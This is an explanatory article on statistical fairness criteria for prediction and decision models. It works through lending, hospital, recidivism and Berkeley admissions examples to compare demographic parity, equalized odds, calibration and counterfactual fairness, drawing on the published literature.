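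| Classifier | Selected | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| B | 43% and 34% | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% |
| C | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% |

Only classifier A meets both criteria, and it is useless. B gives up demographic parity, and C gives up equal false positive rates.

The proof holds only when the outcome has two values. Suppose borrowers can pay on time, pay late or default, and in each group a lender approves everyone who would pay on time, half of those who would pay late and no one who would default. If 20 percent of group 1 would pay on time and 60 percent late, while 40 percent of group 0 would pay on time and 20 percent late, the lender approves 50 percent of each group. Both criteria hold, since approval rates are equal overall and among borrowers with the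 same outcome, even though outcomes differ between the groups and the decision depends on the outcome.

Demographic parity and calibration conflict even more sharply, because even a useless prediction can't satisfy both when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused members, weighted by the number of each. If two groups have the same approval rate, the same repayment rate among approved members and the same repayment rate among refused members, their base rates must also be the same.

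If ignorability holds and base rates differ, a counterfactually fair lender whose decisions are at all related to repayment violates both equalized odds and calibration. An audit of approval rates alone would miss these violations. Bargh and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check equivalent to demographic parity where organisations use profiling to select people for investigation, but they urge auditors to compare base rates before relying on it.

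### The same conflict in a linear model

The university that predicts success after graduation, which Kusner and colleagues contrast with the red cars, has the same structure. Gender affects both a student's academic record, X, and later success, Y, and so does talent, U:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU + ηA.

The record and gender together reveal talent, because U = (X − αA)/β. Substituting this into the equation for success gives

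Y = (γ/β)X + (η − αγ/β)A.

A least-squares regression on X and A therefore fits perfectly and predicts γU + ηA, which changes with gender.

Kusner and colleagues give a different coefficient on U in their supplement, γ − αηv<sub>A</sub>/(βv<sub>U</sub>), which does not follow from these equations. Reusing the covariance of X and Y from the Red Car example, βγv<sub>U</sub>, produces their coefficient, but here the covariance also includes αηv<sub>A</sub> because gender affects both variables. The error does not change their conclusion, since the term ηA is the same either way.

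A counterfactually fair university could predict γU instead. If talent is independent of gender, this satisfies demographic parity. But it violates equalized odds, because the prediction for graduates with the same success y is y − ηA, which differs between the groups by η. For example, if Y = 2U + A, a graduate in group 0 with a talent of 1.5 and a graduate in group 1 with a talent of 1 both reach a success of 3, but their predictions are 3 and 2. The ordinary regression satisfies equalized odds because its prediction always equals the outcome, but it violates demographic parity because its average prediction is one point higher for group 1.

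### When the outcome is the wrong yardstick

Kusner and colleagues would not count the lender's unequal error rates against it. They consider a model in which group affects loan default through employment. Some employers are prejudiced and hire a qualified applicant only if she belongs to the favoured group. An applicant rejected for this reason may have a different chance of default than if she had been hired. A lender that predicted every default correctly would make no errors, but it would be unfair by their definition because it would penalise her for the employer's prejudice.

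They use this argument to address the known conflict between equality of opportunity and calibration. If A and Y are associated and have no common cause, A must affect Y. They conclude that a fair predictor should aim for whatever is closest to Y among the quantities that A does not affect. In their model, this target is independent of A, so its base rates are equal across groups, and they therefore call the conflict "irrelevant". They give the same reply to the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

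Suppose that without discrimination, members of group 0 would also repay whenever U is above 0.3. Measured against that outcome, equalized odds and calibration both hold, because the lender approves 60 of the 70 people in each group who would repay and nobody who would default. But ten of its borrowers in group 0 still default in the actual world.

The "closest" target also depends on how large the groups are. For people with U between 0.3 and 0.5, approval is a mistake in group 0 and refusal is a mistake in group 1. If group 1 is larger, a cut-off of 0.3 gives the fewest mistakes. It matches that group's outcomes exactly, so all the mistakes fall in group 0. If group 0 is larger, the best cut-off is 0.5. Both cut-offs satisfy counterfactual fairness, so it doesn't determine which group's circumstances should set the standard.

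The defence is strongest when the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, where someone with no arrest may only have avoided being caught. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a tool widely used in American health care that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how sick they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care and so spent less. They made up 17.7 percent of the patients the tool selected for extra care, and would have made up 46.5 percent without the bias. Equal error rates in predicting costs would not have corrected this.

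Loan repayment is a harder case. Bargh and colleagues treat it as an objective label, unlike past hiring decisions, because it records whether people paid. But an accurate record of defaults can still reflect discrimination against the borrowers. *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action* (2019) equates counterfactual fairness with what it calls affirmative-action fairness, and the term suits this lender. Ten members of group 0 receive loans because their skills would have been enough to repay them had they belonged to group 1, even though those skills are not enough for them to repay in reality.

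### Who bears the cost of a default

A borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who never got the loan. Silva raises this objection with the example of a business owner who faces ethnic prejudice in the community where the business will operate. A counterfactually fair predictor takes into account how the business would do under every ethnic background, but the owner has to run it under their actual one. Silva therefore questions whether the bank does the owner a favour by lending, "given that the risk is real".

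Silva answers that a higher risk of failure doesn't mean the owner is bound to fail. A bank could use an ordinary prediction to filter out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. But such a filter brings the effect of group back into the decision. In the example, where skill and group determine repayment exactly, a filter that removed applicants certain to default would refuse ten more members of group 0, so the lender would approve 60 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0.

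As with college admissions, Silva would rather spread the cost of failure than refuse the applicant. Governments or charities could provide funds to reduce the borrower's potential losses, or governments could give banks tax incentives. Such a scheme would have to cover ten of the lender's 60 loans to group 0.

Kusner and colleagues discuss the cost to banks in their supplement, after a reviewer asked what happens if discrimination continues once decisions are fair. They acknowledge that it may sound unfair to make banks approve loans at rates that don't match the chances of success. They hope fair lending would lead to more successful businesses owned by women, which would gradually change attitudes and reduce discrimination.

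That depends on some of the additional loans succeeding. Compared with a lender that approves exactly the people who will repay, the counterfactually fair lender makes ten more loans to group 0, and all ten fail. If each of those borrowers had a 40 percent chance of success, about four more businesses would succeed and six more borrowers would default. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a default does and who bears it. Neither counterfactual fairness nor equalized odds takes these into account.

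### A criterion that takes the outcome into account

In medicine, a positive prediction is not always the one a patient would want. Underestimating a patient's risk may leave a disease untreated, and overestimating it may lead to side effects from unnecessary treatment. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, therefore argue against demographic parity for such predictions. In their hospital data, 24.5 percent of men and 16.7 percent of women stayed for at least seven days, so even a perfect prediction of long stays would violate demographic parity.

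They propose a criterion called individual equalized counterfactual odds. It compares a patient with a counterfactual self in another group, as counterfactual fairness does, but requires the same prediction only if the outcome would also be the same. Their equation is

P( Ŷ(a) = ŷ | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = ŷ | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a ),

where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have in group a.

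The perfect predictor now passes, because its predictions differ only where the outcomes do. The lender with the cut-off of 0.4 also passes if the features reveal U. Applicants with U above 0.5 would repay in either group, those below 0.3 would default in either, and the lender treats each of them the same way in both. The criterion exempts applicants in between because their outcome depends on their group. Pfohl and colleagues describe their criterion as an individual-level counterpart of equalized odds, but the lender can meet it and still violate equalized odds, because all of its mistakes involve the exempt applicants.

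When the features leave U uncertain, the equation no longer matches its verbal description, because its two sides can describe people with different backgrounds. Suppose an auditor knows only that an applicant belongs to group 1. If the applicant would repay as a member of group 1, her U is above 0.3 and her chance of approval is 86 percent. If she would repay as a member of group 0, her U is above 0.5 and she is certain to be approved. The lender's decisions therefore violate the equation, even though the lender never treats anyone differently because of group. If there are no features and ignorability holds, the equation is equalized odds.

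Pfohl and colleagues follow the verbal description when they train their models, adding a penalty whenever the actual and counterfactual patients have the same outcome but different predictions. They tested this on the records of 129,633 patients at Stanford, predicting long stays and deaths in hospital. Before they applied the penalty, changing a Black patient's race to any other on average lowered the predicted chance of a long stay, even when the outcome stayed the same.

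With race as the protected attribute, the strongest penalty reduced the measured violation for long stays almost a thousandfold. The model had an 84.3 percent chance of ranking a patient who had a long stay above one who did not, the same as without the penalty and slightly below an ordinary model's 85.1 percent. For deaths, the corresponding chance fell from 89.3 percent in the ordinary model to 80 percent.

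A variational autoencoder generated all of the counterfactual patients and their outcomes, so the results show fairness only according to that model, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Counterfactual fairness requires estimating how a patient's features would change with race, and their criterion also requires estimating how the patient's outcome would change.

### Changing the decision instead of the group

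Unlike counterfactual fairness, *counterfactual equalized odds* uses a counterfactual about the decision rather than the protected attribute. It applies when a prediction leads to an action that can change the outcome. Let Y<sup>0</sup> be the outcome a person would have without the action. The criterion is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y<sup>0</sup>, so it compares actual members of each group who would have the same outcome without the action.

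Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in each group, of whom 50 would die without treatment. In each group, a tool flags 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other patients for treatment. Its true positive rate is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups, so it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. Suppose treatment then saves 30 of the 40 flagged patients who would have died in group 1, but only 10 of the 40 in group 0. Of the patients who actually die, the tool had flagged 10 of 20 in group 1 and 30 of 40 in group 0. Ordinary equalized odds fails because it counts each patient the treatment saves as a false positive.

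A trial that withheld treatment at random could estimate the rates in this criterion. The criterion doesn't require anyone to imagine a patient of another race, which matters because no trial can assign race. It still conflicts with demographic parity, because the proof applies to any binary outcome, including Y<sup>0</sup>.

For loans, the relevant outcome is whether the applicant would repay if the lender approved the application. The first table in this section already uses this outcome, since nobody can repay a loan they never received. The lender therefore fails this version of equalized odds too, but it could not detect the failure from its own records. Those records include repayment only for approved applicants, so the lender could calculate the repayment rates of 100 and 83 percent but not the true or false positive rates.

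## Adult income data: which group criterion follows depends on the source of bias

Both lenders were counterfactually fair, but they satisfied different group criteria. The one that approved applicants by skill satisfied demographic parity but not equalized odds or calibration, and the one that approved them by age satisfied only calibration. Anthis and Veitch trace such differences to the reason group and outcome are associated in the data. If the association comes from errors in the recorded outcome (the "label", in machine learning), a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity. The model satisfies equalized odds if the association comes from selection on the label, and calibration if it comes from selection on the predictors.

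*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity under some causal graphs and equalized odds under others. Anthis and Veitch extended this result to include calibration and tested all three cases on the Adult income data.

### Reading the graphs

A path is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two arrows that meet head to head (→ C ←) block the path, because two causes of the same thing need not be related. Holding C or an effect of C fixed opens the path at that point, as with the mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. Holding any other variable on the path fixed blocks it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent.

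Let W be the part of the features that group A does not affect. Anthis and Veitch consider predictors that take the features but not the group as input. Such a predictor is counterfactually fair only if it is a function of W. A counterfactually fair predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity if W ⊥ A, and equalized odds if W ⊥ A | Y, where Y is the outcome. For calibration, they require Y ⊥ A | W.

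In the graphs below, S records whether a person enters the data. The square brackets show that S is held fixed, since the data contain only people who entered.

| Source of bias | Path between W and group | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | W → true outcome → Y ← A | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | W → Y → [S] ← A | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Y ← W → [S] ← A | Calibration |

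Group may also affect other features, but a counterfactually fair predictor ignores those.

### Errors in the label

In Anthis and Veitch's example, a tool predicts reoffending, and race affects whether the police record crimes but not whether people commit them. Suppose half of each group is under 25, and 60 percent of the younger people and 20 percent of the older ones reoffend. The police record every offence in group 1 and half of those in group 0. The tool flags everyone under 25.

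| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, offence recorded | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, none recorded | 20 | 35 |
| Not flagged, offence recorded | 10 | 5 |
| Not flagged, none recorded | 40 | 45 |

The tool flags 50 percent of each group, because the path from W to A is blocked at Y, where two arrows meet. Equalized odds holds Y fixed, which opens the path. Among people with no recorded offence, the tool flags 33 percent of group 1 and 44 percent of group 0, because more of the young people in group 0 offended without being caught. Calibration fails because the arrow from A to Y bypasses W. Among flagged people, 60 percent of group 1 have a recorded offence, compared with 30 percent of group 0.

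Measured against actual offences, the tool satisfies all three criteria. The records alone can't establish this, because they would look the same if the police recorded every offence and group 0 offended half as often. In that case, the unequal error rates would be real. That case has the same graph as the loan example in which discrimination affected repayment, with an arrow from group to the outcome itself.

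*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments that fit this part of the theory. When the label was biased, the bias was controlled only by criteria that ignored the label, namely demographic parity and leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs.

### Selection on the label

Medical data often cover only patients who had laboratory tests. Sick people are more likely to be tested, and so are richer people. Suppose there are 200 rich and 200 poor patients, and half of each group is ill. A blood marker appears in 80 percent of ill people and 20 percent of healthy people, whatever their income. Every rich patient is tested, but only 80 of the 100 ill poor patients and 20 of the 100 healthy poor patients are. A tool flags everyone with the marker.

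| Tested patients | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ill | 80 | 64 |
| Flagged, healthy | 20 | 4 |
| Not flagged, ill | 20 | 16 |
| Not flagged, healthy | 80 | 16 |

The tool flags 80 percent of the ill patients and 20 percent of the healthy ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Selection opens a path between the marker and income, but the path runs through illness, so holding illness fixed blocks it. The tool fails parity because it flags 50 percent of the rich patients and 68 percent of the poor ones. It also fails calibration because 80 percent of the flagged rich patients are ill, compared with 94 percent of the flagged poor ones.

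### Selection on the predictors

A bank's records cover only people who chose to deal with it, and that choice may depend on both their finances and their group. The lender that approves by age is an example. Age affects repayment, and age and sex together affected who saw the advertisements. Sex is linked to repayment only through age, so among applicants of the same age, sex does not help predict repayment. As a result, 80 percent of approved applicants would repay among both women and men.

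The calibration result is weaker than the results for parity and equalized odds. If W is independent of A, so is every function of W, and the same is true when Y is held fixed. The parity and equalized odds results therefore hold for any counterfactually fair predictor. The calibration condition requires holding W itself fixed, and holding only a function of W fixed may not be enough.

Suppose that 70 percent of applicants aged 31 to 50 would repay, and 90 percent of those over 50. Of the lender's 60 approved women, 40 are over 50, but only 10 of its 40 approved men are. Then 50 of the 60 women would repay (83 percent), and 30 of the 40 men (75 percent). The lender is still counterfactually fair and the graph is unchanged, but calibration fails. Anthis and Veitch state the result for yes-or-no decisions like these, so their statement is too broad. The result holds for a score that gives each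 applicant's true chance of repayment given W.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* draws the same distinction. When groups differ only in their features, the best possible prediction is calibrated across groups, but an arbitrary model may not be. When they differ only in how common the outcome is, any model that uses the features alone satisfies equalized odds.

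### What each assumption contributes

Anthis and Veitch assume that group shares no cause with the features or the outcome. They consider this reasonable because the other variables in a model typically don't cause a protected attribute, but a shared cause could also lie outside the model. Which criteria fail depends on what that cause affects. If family history affects both race and parental wealth, a lender that approves by wealth fails parity and equalized odds. Calibration still holds if repayment depends only on wealth, because race is then linked to repayment only through wealth. If the shared cause instead affects repayment but not wealth, parity holds, but equalized odds and calibration fail.

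They also assume that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", a term from Veitch and colleagues. Formally, this is Y ⊥ X | W, A, which means that once a person's group and W are known, the remaining features give no further information about the outcome. The name is misleading. Anthis and Veitch explain it as meaning that group does not affect the label, but in their own graph for label errors, group does affect the label and the condition still holds. In the Red Car example, race and accidents are not associated, but the condition fails because the car's colour depends on race and also reveals aggression.

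If group affects employment and employment affects repayment, the condition fails, but as with label errors, parity holds and the other two criteria fail. In the clinic, equalized odds doesn't need the condition, because illness causes the test results.

The table extends the three cases to shared causes, with the other assumptions in place. A "yes" under calibration applies to the best prediction from W.

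| Why group and outcome are associated | Parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects the outcome or its record | Yes | No | No |
| A shared cause of group and outcome bypasses W | Yes | No | No |
| Selection on group and outcome | No | Yes | No |
| Selection on group and W | No | No | Yes |
| Group and W share a cause | No | No | Yes |

When two sources of bias are combined, counterfactual fairness may not imply any of the group criteria. This happens, for example, when the police record offences unequally and people are then selected into the data based on their group and recorded offences.

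Only the "no" entries depend on faithfulness. If poverty had halved everyone's chance of a laboratory test, ill or healthy, selection would have created no association between income and illness, and the tool would have met all three criteria. Anthis and Veitch also rely on faithfulness to call the criteria equivalent, and so to infer that meeting the right group criterion implies counterfactual fairness. That inference fails for a predictor whose dependence on group cancels out, and training a model to meet a group criterion can produce such a cancellation.

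### The experiment

Anthis and Veitch gave each person in the Adult data an invented protected attribute that split them into two equal groups. To make the attribute affect a feature, they changed the recorded race of people in group 1 to "Other" with probability 0.8. They treated the result as the unbiased population and made three biased versions of it. Each bias applied only to group 1, with probability 0.8 for label errors, 0.5 for selection on the label and 0.8 for selection on the predictors.

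They then trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each version and measured the gap between the groups under each criterion. A gap of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

| Injected bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

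In every row, the gap is close to zero for the criterion that the graph supports and at least 19 times larger for the other two. Each row is therefore a numerical counterexample to the claim that counterfactual fairness implies the other two. The 82-point calibration gap under label errors is probably so large because the injected error was severe.

The experiment confirms the theory in data built to satisfy its assumptions, but it provides little evidence about sex or race in the real Adult records. If sex affects pay partly through occupation and working hours, the association between the two is not purely spurious. The records also include only people who worked, so they are selected on a variable that sex affects. With both problems present, a counterfactually fair predictor of income need not satisfy any of the three criteria.

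Anthis and Veitch also measured accuracy, to test a theorem that counterfactual fairness need not reduce accuracy in the unbiased population. If the bias comes from selection on the predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in the unbiased population. The same holds for selection on the label if it leaves the overall share of positive outcomes unchanged. In their tests with selection on the label, an ordinary predictor that used the protected attribute was more accurate than the fair one in the biased data (87.7 against 86.1 percent) but less accurate in the unbiased data (85.7 against 86.6 percent). With selection on the predictors, the two were almost equally accurate in both datasets.

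The theorem does not cover label errors. In that case too, the fair predictor did better than the ordinary one on the unbiased data (82.0 versus 80.3 percent), but a model trained on the correct labels reached 86.7 percent.

### Averaging over both groups

To build the fair predictor, Anthis and Veitch first trained an ordinary model f on the features and the protected attribute. For each person, they calculated its prediction with the attribute set to 1 and with it set to 0, then averaged the two:

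f<sub>CF</sub>(x) = P(A = 1) · f(x, 1) + P(A = 0) · f(x, 0).

In the policing example, an ordinary model would predict a recorded offence with probability 60 percent for a young person in group 1 and 30 percent for one in group 0. If the groups are the same size, averaging these predictions gives 45 percent for both. The averaged prediction is counterfactually fair because, when the association is purely spurious, f depends only on W and A, and averaging removes A.

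The method fails when the remaining features depend on the protected attribute. In the red car example, the ordinary regression is 2X − 2A, which is already counterfactually fair. Averaging over race turns it into 2X − 1. A driver with U = 1 then gets a prediction of 1 in group 0 but would get 3 in group 1, because the averaging varies her race without changing the colour of her car. The gap between the groups' average predictions rises from 0 to 2, which is larger than the gap of 1.6 from ignoring race.

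*CAFP* (2026) proposes the same kind of averaging to correct existing models and presents the lack of a causal model as an advantage, but the Red Car example shows the risk of working without one. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) instead averages the predictions for a person's actual and counterfactual features. For the driver with U = 1, both predictions are 2, so the average is fair, but the insurer needs a causal model to know what colour her car would have been.

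### Group metrics as a test

If the causal graph is correct, a predictor that fails the matching group criterion is not counterfactually fair (for calibration, this holds only for the best prediction from W). *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) makes this point for parity in a model without shared causes.

The causal graph is difficult to know. An auditor who applied the parity test to the clinic's tool would find an 18-point gap and wrongly conclude that the tool treats individuals unfairly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* warns that under selection bias, both comparisons of group performance and tests of conditional independence may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how that bias arose.

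Passing the group criterion is much weaker evidence than failing it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences guarantees any minimum share of people whose prediction would stay the same if their group were changed. If a lender approves half of each group, that share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The approval rate can narrow the range: if the lender approves 10 percent of each group, at least 80 percent of the decisions would stay the same. Veitch and colleagues also call the group criterion "necessary but not sufficient", though they found that training models to meet the right criterion worked well on text.

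Jung and colleagues used photographs to test whether counterfactual fairness implies group fairness, and whether the reverse holds. They found that counterfactually fair classifiers can violate equalized odds, which they describe as contrary to earlier work on tabular data. But this finding doesn't contradict Anthis and Veitch's theorem, which excludes features like hair length.

Their later experiments support this explanation. The method that did most to make answers consistent across edited faces also made the classifier rely more on hair length. Lengthening or shortening the hair changed 20 percent of its answers, up from 15 percent. Jung and colleagues then trained a classifier to match an ordinary one's average response to the original and edited faces. For this classifier, editing hair length changed 11 percent of answers, and editing the visible signs of sex changed only 4.4 percent.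 The equalized-odds gap fell from 47 to 13 points.

They also tested the other direction by training classifiers for group fairness and checking whether counterfactual fairness improved. They report a minimal effect and infer that faithfulness fails, but their figures are more mixed. For smile recognition, one method cut the equalized-odds gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the share of answers that changed with the edit fell only from 18 to 16 percent. For hair colour, all five methods reduced that share, from 10.3 percent to between 4.6 and 9.1 percent.

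## Berkeley admissions: when some influence of sex is allowed

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of the protected attribute on a prediction, but some influences may be acceptable. If women tend to apply to departments that refuse most applicants, sex affects their chance of admission even when each department treats women and men alike. Path-specific counterfactual fairness can permit this influence and the resulting gap in admission rates.

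The usual example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, for the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants. In a 1975 article in *Science*, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared the sexes within each department. Few departments showed a statistically significant difference, and about as many of these favoured women as men. After accounting for which departments people had applied to, they found a small but significant bias in favour of women.

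Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% of 108 | 62% of 825 |
| B | 68% of 25 | 63% of 560 |
| C | 34% of 593 | 37% of 325 |
| D | 35% of 375 | 33% of 417 |
| E | 24% of 393 | 28% of 191 |
| F | 7% of 341 | 6% of 373 |
| Total | 30% of 1,835 | 45% of 2,691 |

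Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. Just over half of the men and 7 percent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues recalculated the overall rates as if both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and got 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

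### Blocking one path and permitting another

Let A be an applicant's sex, D the department they apply to, and Ŷ the admission decision. Sex can affect the decision directly (A → Ŷ) or through the choice of department (A → D → Ŷ). In a supplement to the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues treat the direct path as discrimination and the path through department as acceptable. Their Definition 7 covers any set of paths that a modeller judges unfair. It holds fixed the features that lie on none of those paths. For Berkeley, the condition is

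P( Ŷ(a, d) = y | D = d, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′, d) = y | D = d, A = a ),

where Ŷ(a, d) is the decision a person would receive if an intervention set their sex to a and their department to d. An applicant must have the same chance of admission as they would have had with the other sex and the same department.

Chiappa and Gillam define path-specific counterfactual fairness slightly differently. A decision is fair if it matches the one the person would have received had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the Berkeley case this gives the same comparison, because the department stays as it is under the applicant's actual sex.

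Suppose a university has two departments and gives all its applicants an exam scored from 1 to 100. Scores are spread evenly over that range for both sexes and in both departments. Physics admits everyone who scores above 40, and history everyone who scores above 80.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to physics | 75 | 25 |
| Admitted to physics | 45 | 15 |
| Apply to history | 25 | 75 |
| Admitted to history | 5 | 15 |
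| Admitted overall | 50% | 30% |

The history department rejects a woman with a score of 50, and it would also have rejected her if she had been a man applying to history. The same holds for every applicant in either department, so the university satisfies path-specific counterfactual fairness. It still admits 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women.

As with parental wealth, if each department treats men and women the same, the gap disappears only when both departments admit the same share of their applicants. The university could also reach parity by having history admit 35 of its 75 female applicants (47 percent) and still 20 percent of the men, but history would then be treating applicants differently because of their sex.

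### The verdict of the ordinary definition

Under ordinary counterfactual fairness, changing an applicant's sex can also change the department they apply to. Suppose 50 of the women who applied to history would have applied to physics if they had been men. Of these, the 20 with scores between 41 and 80 were rejected but would have been admitted. The women's admission rate would have risen from 30 to 50 percent, so the whole gap between men and women is an effect of sex.

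*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that ordinary counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this graph if no variables share an unobserved cause. The argument is the general proof of parity under ignorability. The gap of almost ten points at Berkeley is far too large to be due to chance, so under these assumptions the university's admissions violated ordinary counterfactual fairness, even if no department discriminated.

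The proof also works if department and admission share an unobserved cause that is unrelated to sex. But it assumes no selection, which is doubtful here because almost twice as many men as women applied to Berkeley. If selection made the two groups of applicants differ in background, as it did with the law school applicants, unequal rates would not be enough to establish a violation.

### Testing for a direct effect

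To test the path-specific criterion, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* first assumes that department and admission share no unobserved cause. Under this assumption, Definition 7 implies Ŷ ⊥ A | D, meaning that each department admits women and men at the same rate. If both sexes apply to every department, equal rates within each department also imply Definition 7.

Like the original definition, Definition 7 compares only chances of admission, so a department can satisfy it even if changing an applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Under a stricter criterion that requires the decision to stay the same, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* counts different admission rates for men and women within a department as proof of unfairness, but calls the question "undecidable" when the rates match.

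Averaging over departments can also hide differences. The *natural direct effect* of sex on the female applicants compares their actual admission rate with the rate they would have had if they had applied to the same departments but been treated as men. If there are no shared causes, this effect can be calculated from the six-department figures. At the men's rates, departments A, B, D and F would have admitted about 34 fewer women, while C and E would have admitted about 32 more. The women's overall rate would have stayed at 30 percent, so the average direct effect is almost zero even though men's and women's rates differ considerably in some departments.

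In Department A, the admission rate for women was 20 percentage points higher than for men. If the department had been equally likely to admit women and men, a difference this large would occur only about 3 times in 100,000. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, relying on the 1975 analysis, reports too little evidence to reject equal rates within departments, but Department A provides strong evidence against them. If there is no shared cause, Department A therefore violates the path-specific criterion, in favour of women. Alternatively, the 108 women who applied there may have been stronger candidates than the men.

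### When department and admission share a cause

The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that comparing the sexes within a department can be misleading if something affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Kruskal's example was an applicant's state of residence. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* adds the example of technical skills that matter to a particular department.

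Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group has strong technical skills. All the men apply to engineering, but only the 50 skilled women do. If engineering admits every skilled applicant, it favours neither sex, yet it admits 50 percent of the male applicants and 100 percent of the female applicants. If it discriminates against women by admitting every skilled man but only half of the skilled women, the two admission rates become equal at 50 percent.

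*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* therefore replaces the comparison of rates with a weaker test that allows for a shared cause, using Pearl's *instrumental-variable inequalities*. For each department d, and with a and a′ standing for the two sexes in either order,

P( D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = a ) + P( D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = a′ ) ≤ 1.

The first term is the share of one sex that applies to department d and gets in. The second is the share of the other sex that applies there and does not. The reasoning goes as follows:

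1. Suppose sex has no direct effect. Each person then has a fixed answer to whether department d would admit them, whatever their sex.
2. The women who apply to d and get in are some of the women d would admit. The men who apply to d and don't get in are some of the men d would refuse.
3. Sex is independent of the background variables, so the share of people whom d would admit is the same for both sexes. Call it s. The first term is then at most s and the second at most 1 − s, so their sum is at most 1.

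The Berkeley data easily satisfy the inequalities. By the counts in *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory*, Department C admitted 120 men and refused 391 women, or 4 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women who applied to the six departments. The sum of these proportions, about 0.26, is the largest for any department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* also drew a million sets of probabilities from a Bayesian posterior based on the data, and none violated the inequalities. It concludes that these data cannot settle whether the admissions were fair.

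This result is very weak evidence of fairness. If all six departments had admitted every man and refused every woman, the largest sum would have been only 0.44, again in Department C, and the inequalities would still have held. They can fail only if a department attracts a large share of the applicants, and Berkeley's applicants were spread over many departments.

A better test would need more information. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that whenever data on two sexes, two possible decisions and any number of departments satisfy the inequalities, some model without a direct effect fits the data exactly. For the university that admits only men, this model would be far-fetched. Everyone would have to choose a different department if their sex changed, and the department they chose as a man would have to admit them, while the one they chose as a woman would have to reject them.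 The three recorded variables can't rule this out, but records of applicants' qualifications might.

The same paper applies both tests to 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57 percent of the men and 3.68 percent of the women. Here the gap remains when students in the same academic field are compared. The awards are unfair if field and distinction share no unobserved cause. If they might share one, the data again satisfy the inequalities, and whether the awards are fair is undecidable.

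Chiappa and Gillam suggest estimating the effect along each path with a model that includes the unobserved cause. This could give a definite answer for Berkeley, but the answer would depend on the model's assumptions about that cause.

### Is choice of department a fair path?

Kusner and colleagues accept the higher rejection rate among women if applicants control their choice of department, arguing that free will then overrides any cultural conditions behind the choice. Chiappa and Gillam also regard the effect through department as fair. A practical argument supports the same view, since a history department can't admit more students merely because some of its applicants would have preferred physics under other circumstances.

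Others may doubt that the choice was free. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell themselves thought that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. They cleared the admissions committees, but not everyone who had influenced the applicants. The university could also be partly responsible. Women might avoid a department because it has treated its female students badly, or because its advertising discourages them. A university could also cut places in the departments that attract the most women. None of this would appear as a direct effect of sex on admission.

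Under American law, an effect can be unlawful even when it passes through another variable. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and fewer Black than white applicants had one. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirement because the company had not shown that a diploma was needed for those jobs.

The path through department may be partly fair and partly unfair. Return to the 50 women who would have applied to physics as men. Suppose 25 of them stayed away because physics had a reputation for hostility to women, and the other 25 simply preferred history. The graph then needs another variable for being deterred, with the path sex → deterred → department → admission. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a procedure for changing sex along chosen paths only. For a deterred woman with a score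 of 50, it works in two passes:

1. Compute every variable with her actual sex. The reputation deters her, so she applies to history, which refuses her.
2. Change her sex only where it affects whether she is deterred, and recompute what follows. Nothing now deters her, but her sex still affects her preferences as before. She applies to physics and gets in.

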